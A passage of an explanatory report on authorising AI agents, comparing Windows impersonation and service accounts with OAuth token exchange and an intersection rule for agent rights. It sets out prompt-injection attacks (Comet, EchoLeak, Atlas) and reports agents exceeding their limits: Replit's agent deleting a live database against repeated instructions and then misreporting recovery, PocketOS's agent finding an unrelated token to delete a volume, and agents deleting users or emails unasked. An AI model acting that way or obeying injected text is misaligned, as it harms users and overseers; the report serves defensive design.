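Individuals have continued to submit alternatives. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover consent, policy and chains of agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a stricter way to use existing features, with tokens tied to one service and one sender that lose authority as agents pass them on. Neither had become a standard by early December 2026. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP bases its rules, was also still a draft when the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* listed a revision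 from March.

The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September, with more scheduled for October, about whether its older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan, a consultant who follows internet standards, cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion there does not mean acceptance. At the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how to identify agents, and a separate session considered how to trace what agents do for their users. Flanagan notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that much of the discussion covered problems that standards groups have worked on for decades.

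Companies can use token exchange without waiting for these drafts. FusionAuth, which sells login software, added RFC 8693 exchange for agents in version 1.70. But until companies agree on how to fill in the fields, one system may misinterpret another's tokens. For example, Red Hat reverses the subject and actor, so a service that follows the standard would confuse the two.

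## Agents with all of their user's rights

A full-rights agent can do everything its user can do, because it runs in the user's session or holds the user's credentials. Many coding and browser agents work this way. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, can likewise read whatever the signed-in employee can read when it searches for information.

### The case for reusing the user's rights

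Suppose Maria can open the payroll folder and Tom can't, and both ask Copilot about the company's plans for next year's salaries. Microsoft explains that Copilot searches only the mail, chats and documents that the person asking has permission to open, so it can use the payroll folder to answer Maria but not Tom. The company's existing security and privacy policies still apply, and both employees must first pass the usual login checks.

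The argument for giving an agent all of its user's rights is the same as for Windows impersonation. The organisation has already decided who may read what, so the agent doesn't need separate rules. The agent's permissions also change when the user's do. If an administrator removes Maria from the Payroll group, she and her agent both lose the group's access, although on Windows this may not happen until her current session ends.

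A second policy could take a lot of work. If each of the 500 employees in the earlier example had an agent with its own account, and each agent might need any of 40 services, someone would have to decide whether to allow each of 20,000 combinations of agent and service. Rules for whole groups would reduce that number, but agents do far more varied things than ordinary programs. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform. They want an employee's assistant to be able to inherit the employee's access to documents, so that the organisation doesn't have to rewrite its rules.

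The same paper says that agents should not impersonate users and should have identities of their own. This is compatible with giving an agent its user's rights, since a service could apply Maria's document permissions to a request and still record that her agent made it.

An agent that reuses its user's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. Microsoft advises administrators to look for overshared content, clean up unused sites and make sure every site has a valid owner before they introduce Copilot. A salary file that somebody accidentally shared with the whole company may do little harm while nobody knows where it is, but an assistant that searches everything Tom can open may find it the first time he asks about pay. This could happen even though Copilot follows the permissions exactly.

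### Which impersonation risks an agent inherits

A server that impersonates its clients becomes more dangerous when a powerful client connects, and an agent with all of its user's rights is likewise more dangerous when that user is powerful. On the invented file server, Tom's agent could open 200 documents, while an agent that Priya started from her administrator account could open all 10,000 files. An attacker who took over an impersonating server would have to wait for Priya to connect. Her agent has her rights whenever it runs, and the attacker may only need to get it to read some text. Priya can avoid much of this risk by running the agent from an ordinary account and logging on as an administrator only for work that requires it.

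Whether an attacker can steal a reusable credential depends more on the arrangement. An agent in Maria's session uses her Windows token, which stays on her computer, but it can also read any passwords and keys that she can read, and those work elsewhere. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* demonstrated the problem with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. After a user asked Comet to deal with a malicious calendar invitation, the agent could open the user's password manager and send the stored passwords to the attacker. The attack could also take over the password manager account. It required no software flaw, because the user was already logged in and the agent was using the browser as its makers intended. A stolen password normally works until somebody changes it, whereas a stolen Kerberos TGT lasts at most seven days by default.

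A browser agent often has the reach of unconstrained Kerberos delegation, unlike an agent that holds one web token for one service. *Agentic Browser Security*, from Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet's agent had the user's full privileges on every site where the user was logged in, potentially including banks, private mail and company systems. Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops a page on one site from reading pages on another, but it is little help if an agent reads a hostile page and then acts on the user's bank account, because the agent has access to both.

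What an agent can access depends partly on how it is designed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with agents and found that the ways the agents could interact with web pages varied widely. In the least restrictive designs, a malicious site that succeeded with a prompt injection could use the agent to steal content from other sites or act as the user on those sites. They carried out a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one.

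The risk that carries over most fully to full-rights agents is that logs can't distinguish the agent from its user. South calls this an accountability gap and adds that a user's intent is harder to establish when an agent acts for her. When Maria clicks a button or submits a form, her action is a fairly clear record of what she wanted. If she instead gives an agent a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, the agent has to infer what she wants. If the salary spreadsheet later turns up outside the company, a log entry with her name on it can't show whether she asked the agent to send it, and she may not be able to prove that she didn't.

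### Risks that disappear with a single user

Several problems with impersonation arise because a server works for many people at once. If a thread doesn't return to the server's identity after handling Maria's request, it may handle Tom's with her rights. If the impersonation call fails and the program continues, the thread may use the rights of a powerful service account. An agent that Maria runs on her own computer has neither problem, because its process always runs as Maria and has no stronger account to revert to.

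An attacker who controls Tom's agent also can't build up other people's access by waiting, as one who controlled the file server with the limited account could. That attacker could reach 6,020 files after 30 clients had connected. Controlling Tom's agent gives an attacker all of Tom's access, but the other 29 people are affected only if Tom can reach their files or the attacker uses his account to deceive them.

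Only full-rights agents that serve a single user have these advantages. Microsoft describes Copilot as a shared service, so its software has to keep thousands of employees' requests separate, as a file server does. A flaw in that separation could expose one employee's files to another even if every permission were correct.

Sharing an agent within a team is harder still. Suppose Maria and Tom give instructions to the same agent in a group chat. If the agent uses Maria's rights, Tom can use it to read a payroll file that he can't open himself. If it switches to the rights of whoever wrote last, Tom could still see the file's contents, because the agent may already have read the file for Maria and added it to the text that the model uses to answer him. South reported in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by people with different permissions.

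### When every access check passes

A Windows file server runs fixed code, so when it opens a document for Maria, the contents don't affect what it does next, even if they include hostile instructions.

An agent's model chooses the next action based on all the text it receives, including text from people who have no right to give it instructions. In the earlier example, a stranger sent a message to Maria's mailbox telling her agent to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The table shows the checks on each step, and its last column shows what would happen if the system checked the stranger's rights instead of Maria's.

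| Step | Check with Maria's rights | Check with the stranger's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read Maria's mail | Allowed, it is her mailbox | Refused |
| Open the salary spreadsheet | Allowed, she may read it | Refused |
| Send it from Maria's account | Allowed, she may send mail | Refused |

Every check in the middle column correctly determines whether Maria may perform the action. Impersonation solved Hardy's compiler problem because the user who named the billing file had no right to write to it. Here, the system checks the rights of Maria, who does have permission, and never checks those of the person who wanted the action. Impersonation therefore keeps a confused deputy within its client's rights but does not prevent it from misusing them.

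The approach in the last column would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the agent from doing what Maria asked, which was to read her mail. The check would have to use Maria's rights for her own request and the stranger's for anything that follows from the stranger's message. Surapani and colleagues describe this in terms of two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of text came from. They call prompt injection a way around authorisation, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. An ordinary access check uses only the first record, but they argue that a system should consult both before each tool call.

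A model can't reliably keep the second record itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that developers try to detect hostile instructions, mark some text as data, or train models to give real instructions priority. All these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The NCSC therefore suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the system around that.

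According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency also advises that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it. An agent with all of Maria's rights meets this standard if she is the only party, but falls far short if everyone who can email her counts as a party.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sold security software for AI, built a real attack much like the one on Maria. Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions, and sensitive data left the company without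 the employee clicking anything.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says the attack could expose anything in the model's context (the text it was working from), including the whole chat history and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also found no sign that attackers had used it before the public disclosure in June.

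The model had the rights of the employee asking the question. Ravia compares it to a Unix program that runs with higher rights than whoever started it, and that a program with few rights can use to reach protected files. The email corresponds to the program with few rights. Ravia considers this a breach of least privilege, because an external email should not be able to draw on internal data.

An identity with fewer rights would have reduced the damage, but might not have prevented it. If Copilot had been able to read only the personnel department's site while answering a question about leave, it could have leaked only what was on that site and in the conversation. But people use Copilot because it can combine their mail, files and chats, and they often don't know in advance where the answer is. Narrower access to files also would not have stopped the data from leaving when the employee's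 browser displayed the answer, because displaying it required no permission to send anything.

Restricting what Copilot could read would have helped most. An identity with no access to external email would never have retrieved the attacker's message. Aim Labs is inconsistent about whether customers could have set this up. Its short guide says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email, while Ravia's full report says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Ignoring external email would also have made Copilot less useful to anyone who works with customers or suppliers.

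### A live database at Replit

Agents with all of their user's rights can also cause serious harm when nobody attacks them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build a web application for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

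Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. The warnings were text for the model to process and did not change the agent's permissions. Afterwards the agent told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

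The agent had direct access to the live database as part of the development project. At that time, Replit's applications used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent therefore appears to have used the project's own access rather than anything it had stolen or found, and its connection would have looked legitimate in a log.

Here a narrower identity would have prevented the harm. An agent needs a database to test its code, but testing rarely requires changing customers' records. SaaStr says that separating the test and live databases would have prevented the deletion, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now can't modify the live database and can read its data only through a read-only copy.

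The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. When a developer publishes a new version, Replit applies the test database's structural changes to the live one, so a column that the agent removed in testing could disappear from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the developer's approval. This protection depends on the developer reading the warning carefully, but the risk is much smaller than that of letting an agent delete the database on its own.

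### A credential mismatch at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single request that took nine seconds. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

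The agent's credentials didn't match what the staging system expected. Without being asked to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also permitted deleting volumes, and this volume turned out to hold the live data.

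When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This output, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. It does confirm that the model's context included written rules against destructive commands, and that these rules did not prevent the deletion.

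*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, describes the token and the deletion the same way. Railway's interface accepted the request because the token was valid, as it would have accepted one from a person's command line or an automated script. Crane's customers spent the following Saturday without records of their recent bookings, and he initially had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data.

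Crane's token covered the whole Railway account, and Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, some of which could be limited to one environment, but that its website didn't make the choice obvious.

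Neither account settles whether those options would have helped. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume. But if Crane needed the token to manage the live system's web addresses, it would have had to cover the live environment, and so could still have deleted the volume. He needed a limit by operation, such as permission only to change web addresses. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the OAuth tokens have permissions of that kind, and Railway designed those tokens for other companies' applications.

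Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. This limits the damage from any mistaken deletion, whether a person or a program requests it. The change would not have stopped the agent from using the token for something that can't be undone, such as copying customers' data to another company.

Limiting the agent itself would have helped earlier. The token was on the user's computer, and an agent that runs as the user can open the user's files. If the agent had run under a separate account with access only to the files for its staging task, the operating system would have blocked it from opening the file containing the token. The agent would still have had the mismatched credentials and might have tried something else, but it would have needed another credential to reach the live database.

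## Agents with accounts of their own

An agent with its own account can open only what someone has allowed that account to open, even if its user can open far more. Microsoft began adding such accounts, which resemble Windows service accounts, to Windows 11 in 2025.

### A second user on the PC

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the design together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that operates a person's programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. Windows creates a separate standard account for the agent, without administrator rights. The programs the agent uses also run under this account. Maria can share files with the agent as she would with a relative who has an account on the same PC, and Windows checks the agent's own token against each file's access control list.

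The agent also works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, called the agent workspace. Maria can keep working in her session, and the agent has only a limited view of what she does there. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a user who tries to shut down the PC while the agent is active may get a warning that someone else is still using it.

Microsoft says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that it will defend under its usual criteria. Those criteria cover the boundary between users but not the one between services, so Microsoft is promising more for the workspace than for two services that share the Local Service account.

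The feature is off by default, and Windows creates no agent accounts until it is enabled. Only an administrator can enable it, and the setting applies to everyone who uses the PC. Agents can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, enabling the feature gave agents read and write access to all six. In preview versions since December 2025, Windows asks the user for consent by default, and a settings page for each agent lets the user always allow access, decide each time or always refuse. These options apply to the six folders as a group. Agents can also use any program installed for all users and any folder that every logged-on user can open.

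How much this protects Maria depends on where she keeps her files. The agent can't open a file of passwords stored elsewhere in her profile. But many people keep nearly all their work in those six folders. If the salary spreadsheet is in Documents and Maria has allowed access, the agent can read, change or delete it. At PocketOS, where an agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, an account like this would have helped only if the file had been outside the shared folders.

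### What was available in late 2026

Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) described agent workspace as a private preview. Microsoft's guide to the feature, last updated in December 2025, still describes it as experimental.

Microsoft's newer work centres on Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer or administrator define what an agent may use and have Windows enforce those limits. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) announced an early preview in June 2026 with two main forms of isolation. Process isolation restricts an agent's code while it runs in the user's own environment. Session isolation gives the agent its own user account and a separate session, so only this form follows the service-account model. GitHub's command-line coding agent adopted process isolation, which Microsoft recommends for coding because it is fast.

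MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Execution Containers GA*, 2026), but some related tools were not ready. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that Entra, the company's identity service, will "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that policies for managing MXC's process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were not yet available either.

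Noureen (2026) reports in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* that by its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft was presenting MXC as a framework for governing agents across a company. Yet the coding agent in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still runs in the user's session. Windows can tag the agent's processes and tokens so that an investigator can identify its work, and can run its tool calls inside containers. A separate account is therefore one of several options in Windows 11, and an agent gets one only if somebody chooses that option.

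### Entra identities and Microsoft's advice

An account on Maria's PC is of little use on other machines. Entra, which manages logins for organisations, can give an agent an identity that works across a company's systems. For example, Windows 365 for Agents runs agents on PCs in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gives these agents a dedicated Entra user account, separate from human users' accounts, and ties the identity to the session instead of the machine. MXC's session isolation can use either an Entra identity or a local one.

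If an attacker takes over an agent on a cloud PC, the company can discard that PC without affecting Maria's. But the attacker may already have used the agent's account on other services, so the account's permissions matter as much as the machine the agent runs on.

In July 2026, Microsoft published advice on those permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, a written purpose and a named person responsible for it. Administrators should not reuse an existing service account or share one secret among several agents, because they could then not tell the agents apart or shut down just one. Each role should match a small task, such as drafting a support ticket, and an agent that both investigates and repairs faults should use a separate role for each.

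Most of this would also have been good advice for a Windows service in 2003. Microsoft's warning about combinations of permissions is more specific to agents. An agent with access to mail, files, support tickets and source code may seem harmless in each system, but it can carry information from one to another in ways nobody approved. An administrator who reviews the systems one at a time would miss this.

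### One account serving many people

An agent that serves a whole company from one account needs access to everything any of its users might legitimately request. If the software around the model doesn't check who asked, Tom can use the agent to open a payroll file, and the agent becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) tested a version of this problem. Okta, which sells identity software, set up an MCP server for a finance department with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. Okta then had an assistant agent request access for three fictional employees. For each one, the agent first asked to read the employee's own salary, then also to read all salaries, and finally to change them as well.

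Okta ran the requests in two configurations. In the first, it registered the agent as a service application, the kind of identity companies use for ordinary programs, and the agent obtained tokens through an RFC 8693 exchange. In the second, the agent had a dedicated identity and used Cross-App Access, a newer procedure that Okta helped write.

| Employee | Entitled to | Requests granted, service application | Requests granted, dedicated identity |
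|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, engineer | Read own salary | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Alice, compensation planner | Read all salaries | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Bob, finance chief | Read and change all salaries | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The service application received all the rights it requested, including three sets that the employee, Charlie, did not have. Okta describes the result as an ordinary employee gaining access to the company's entire salary ledger. It published tokens as evidence, including one that would let Charlie's agent read every salary, but did not show the agent retrieving any salaries. That token listed Charlie as its subject, so a finance server that also checked his permissions could still have refused access.

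Okta attributes the difference to the agent's identity, but the test also changed how the agent got its token. Under RFC 8693, an authorisation server applies its own policy, so a server that compared the requested scopes with Charlie's groups could have refused the exchange in the first configuration too. The test is convincing evidence that this kind of setup can give an agent more access than its user has, but weaker evidence that companies need a dedicated agent identity, which Okta sells, to prevent it.

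### An agent that deleted every user

An agent's account can also have more permissions than its job requires, even if only one team uses it. Zitadel's *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem* describes a team that was building an application with an agent's help. The team gave the agent a service account in its identity system, with broad permissions so that it could create and manage users. The agent then used the account to delete every user, including the administrator, so nobody could log in to repair the damage.

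Zitadel makes identity software and is developing a product for agents. It does not name the team or say when the incident happened, so outsiders can't check the details. The failure it describes is simple and resembles the one at PocketOS. The system accepted a valid credential for an operation the credential permitted.

Checking the rights of the person who set the task might not have prevented this, because someone who builds an application's login system may well be an administrator who is allowed to delete users. The agent's account needed narrower rights, such as permission to create users but not delete them. Giving an agent a separate account makes such limits possible, but someone still has to set them.

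### The intersection rule

The salary test and the deletion each lacked a different check. Okta's authorisation server did not apply Charlie's limits to his agent, and the team in Zitadel's account had not put tight enough limits on the agent itself. The intersection rule applies both:

**effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, here the actions that both the user and the agent may perform. Suppose Maria and Tom share an office agent that may read the payroll and project folders and send email outside the company.

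| Action | Maria | Tom | Agent | Agent for Maria | Agent for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll folder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the payroll folder | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read the project folder | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete the project folder | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send email outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent has three rights of its own but only two when it works for either person. Tom can't use it to read the payroll folder, however he words his request, and hostile text in one of his documents can't make it open that folder either. The agent also can't delete the project folder, although Tom could delete it himself.

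Neither of the older Windows models gives this result. Take the file server with 10,000 files, of which Tom may open 200 and Priya, the administrator, may open all. An agent whose account covers the 9,000 shared documents could open these numbers of files for them:

| Whose rights the server checks | For Tom | For Priya |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, as in impersonation | 200 | 10,000 |
| The agent's, as with a service account | 9,000 | 9,000 |
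| Both, under the intersection rule | 200 | 9,000 |

The restricted token in Windows relies on a similar double check.

The rule doesn't prevent misuse of permissions that the user and the agent both have. While the agent is working for Maria, a stranger's email could still get it to send out a payroll file, because both she and the agent are allowed to read the file and send mail. The rule also can't stop the agent from telling Tom, in a shared conversation, what it has already read for Maria.

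An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Zitadel recounts how, in February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from a safety researcher's inbox after she had asked it only to suggest which ones to delete or archive. The conversation had grown so long that the software replaced it with a summary that left out her instruction. She had the right to delete her own mail, so if the agent's account had also had that right, the intersection rule would have allowed every deletion.

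### Where to compute the overlap

The model can't be trusted to make the comparison, because an attacker's text may influence its output. The software around the model could do it, but then a bug or a takeover there would expose everything the agent's account can open. Microsoft's MXC announcement makes the general point that an agent cannot be its own security authority. The remaining options are the authorisation server, which issues the token, and the service that holds the data.

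In Okta's second configuration, Charlie's agent sent the finance system's authorisation server a signed statement that named both Charlie and the agent and listed the requested scopes, including permission to read all salaries. The server refused to issue a token rather than reduce the request to what Charlie was entitled to, so the agent would have had to ask again for Charlie's salary alone. Windows also refuses an entire file request when only some of the requested rights are available.

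A check at this point can go out of date. The salary tokens in Okta's test were valid for an hour, and an employee could change jobs or leave during that time. Windows tokens go out of date in the same way. According to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, which runs courses on managing the identities of programs, the software company WorkOS advises comparing the user's current rights with the agent's at every tool call.

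The authorisation server may also have too little information. It can establish that Maria and the agent may both read files, but usually only the document service has a record of who may open each one. The authorisation server therefore needs to limit the kinds of action, and the document service needs to check each file. Microsoft likewise advises services to recheck an agent's role and scopes on every call, even if another component has already done so.

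The service can apply the full rule only if it receives both identities. If it receives only the agent's, it lets the agent open all 9,000 documents for Tom, and the component in front of the service has to filter them. If it receives only the user's, it opens all 10,000 files for Priya, and the limits on the agent's account have no effect. An older database that checks only the user in a Kerberos ticket has the second problem. An authorisation server can partly compensate by writing the agent's limits into a token's scopes, if the scopes are precise enough and the service enforces them.

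On a PC with a local agent account, Windows checks only the agent's token when the agent opens a file. The user's rights matter earlier, when the user decides what to share. Microsoft says an agent must never have more rights than the user who starts it, but an access control list does not enforce that by itself. If Maria gave the agent access to a team folder and an administrator later removed her from the team, the agent's entry would stay on the list until somebody deleted it.

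### What separate accounts cost

Under the intersection rule, all 500 employees at the company with 40 services could share one agent identity. The company would then make only 40 decisions about agent access instead of 20,000, because its existing permissions already distinguish what Maria can access from what Tom can. But the shared agent's account would need enough access to serve all 500 employees. If one service failed to check the user's permissions, any employee could use the agent to reach everything in that service that the agent's account permits.

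Accounts can also outlast their purpose. In the Windows preview, some company PCs kept the managed profiles of agent accounts after the agent had finished, a fault Microsoft said it was working to fix. Leftover profiles are a minor problem compared with the forgotten server accounts that SpecterOps found still trusted for unconstrained delegation, but both were left in place after they were no longer needed. An administrator needs to know which agents still exist before deciding what they may do.

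Permissions tend to grow even on accounts that people use every day. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write permission without reconsidering the role. Each step seems reasonable, and nobody has an obvious reason to remove the access. Microsoft recommends regular reviews and a new approval whenever the agent's work changes substantially. It also suggests granting some rights only while a task lasts.

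NHI Mgmt Group cites a 2026 survey in which 70 per cent of organisations gave AI systems more access than a person doing the same job. The survey found an incident rate of 76 per cent for AI systems with too many privileges and 17 per cent for those with least privilege. But organisations that limit their agents carefully probably take more care in other ways too, so the survey can't show how many incidents narrower access would have prevented.

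A separate account makes the agent visible in a log but can hide the person it was working for, as happened with database logs in the older service-account model. Microsoft therefore recommends recording the agent, the role it used, the action, the user it acted for, and an identifier that links entries across systems. The document service can rely on the user's name if it comes in a token that the authorisation server signed, but if the agent adds the name to the request itself, an attacker who controls the agent could enter any user's name.

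## Narrowing what an agent is delegated

Under the intersection rule, the office agent that Maria and Tom share can read the payroll folder and send email outside the company whenever it works for Maria, even if she only asked it to sort support tickets. To prevent this, somebody has to limit the agent's rights to what the task needs. Microsoft narrowed what Windows servers could do with other people's identities in several ways, and most of them have some counterpart for agents.

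### Counterparts to the Windows restrictions

Constrained delegation gave a server a fixed list of services where it could act for users. A web token's closest equivalent is its audience. If services check the audience, a thief who copies the agent's token for the ticket system can't use it to read Maria's mail. A signed web token also avoids the weakness Solino found in Kerberos tickets, because the signature covers the audience. But the Windows list limited which tickets a server could get, while an audience limits only the token that carries it. The authorisation server still has to refuse the agent a token for the mail service if the agent shouldn't have one.

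An agent often uses a service to reach the destination that matters. A token for the mail service lets the agent write to anyone with an email address, so a separate control has to limit the recipients.

Resource-based delegation moved the list to the owner of the data. OAuth calls the person who approves a program's access the "resource owner", though at work that person may not own the data. Maria can read the salary spreadsheet, for example, but it belongs to the company, and the head of payroll may not want any agent to open it. A document service could refuse certain agents if its tokens name them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which an organisation can set permanent rules that no task can override. Those rules apply between an agent and its tools, so the head of payroll would have to persuade everyone who runs an agent to install them, whereas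 Windows needs only the one list on the database's account.

Windows administrators can also exempt an account from delegation. An authorisation server could do the same by refusing every token exchange that names Priya's administrator account as the subject. This would stop only agents that need a token from that server, not one that Priya starts in her own Windows session. Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

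A write-restricted Windows service can read widely but can write only where an access list allows it. Many online services offer read-only scopes for a similar purpose, though products don't always use them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar requested permission to change and delete data, although the product offered only reading. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a person review high-risk actions that change data, and it lists skipping this review to save time as a common mistake.

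Short lifetimes carry over to agents most easily. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire automatically, and Ibrahim and Li give an example of a delegation that lasts ten seconds. A short lifetime mainly helps against a thief who uses a token later. It does much less against an agent's mistakes, because they can happen before the token expires. The deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

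Two OAuth standards, RFC 8705 and RFC 9449, also let a service bind a token to its holder's secret key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. Binding doesn't help if hostile text steers the agent, because the agent has both the token and the key.

An agent's authority can also change after an action is approved but before it takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue while new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number just before the order takes effect. An order approved under version 41 would then fail under version 42, and the agent would need a new approval. The tests covered only a simulated trading system.

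| Windows restriction | Agent counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of services | Token audience | In OAuth standards, and mandatory for MCP servers that use authorisation |
| Consent of the data's owner | A service's own rules about which agents it accepts | Possible if tokens name the agent, but RFC 8693 and MCP define no such list |
| Accounts exempt from delegation | An authorisation server that refuses tokens for certain users | Possible as a local policy, but RFC 8693 and MCP have no setting for it |
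| Reading without writing | Read-only scopes and human approval of changes | Common in products |
| Expiring tickets | Short-lived tokens, which may also be bound to a key | In OAuth standards, with binding optional |
| None | A fresh check just before an action takes effect | Shajari's version is a proposal |

### Chains of agents

An agent can give part of its work to a second agent, which may give part of that to a third. If each agent hands over its own token, the last one in the chain has as much authority as the first. The usual remedy is attenuation, the rule that each agent may reduce the authority it passes on but never increase it.

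Some token formats enforce this cryptographically. In one of them, the macaroon, the issuer uses a secret key, *k*, to sign the token's identifier. A holder can add a restriction by computing a new signature from the old one:

- s₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "tickets 1 to 12")

HMAC is a standard signing function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The next agent receives both restrictions but only the last signature, s₂. To remove "tickets 1 to 12" it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. The issuer has *k*, so it can recompute the whole series and check that no restriction is missing.

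Agent standards don't yet require attenuation. An RFC 8693 exchange can reduce a token's scopes but doesn't have to, and Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no rule in MCP that authority must narrow from one agent to the next. For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes that software set a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the model sees any repository text or tool output. Sub-agents can't receive authority beyond that ceiling, although the main agent's model still proposes how much each one gets.

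Narrowing permissions at each delegation also doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but together they can buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single purchase for one agent before either places an order.

### "Delegation Without Trust"

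Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the output of an agent's model, and test whether the attacker can then exceed the authority delegated to the agent. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

Dantuluri and Sundi considered four attacks. An attacker could trick an agent into misusing rights it legitimately holds, steal and reuse a token, get an agent to acquire more rights than its task needs, or take over a sub-agent that has too many rights. All four succeeded against a simple system they built to represent common practice, in which every agent shares one powerful token and the model decides what to allow.

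They then examined four widely used ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's specification. The first three had no built-in limits on delegated authority, while MCP had partial ones, including its audience rule. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an independent audit, found a similar gap in a partly different set of frameworks. These frameworks control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't authorise each call.

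Deployed systems may be weaker than the standard. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40 per cent offered tools without requiring a login. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one login flaw in each.

As a remedy, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that works only for the agent receiving it. It also checks every tool call without using the model.

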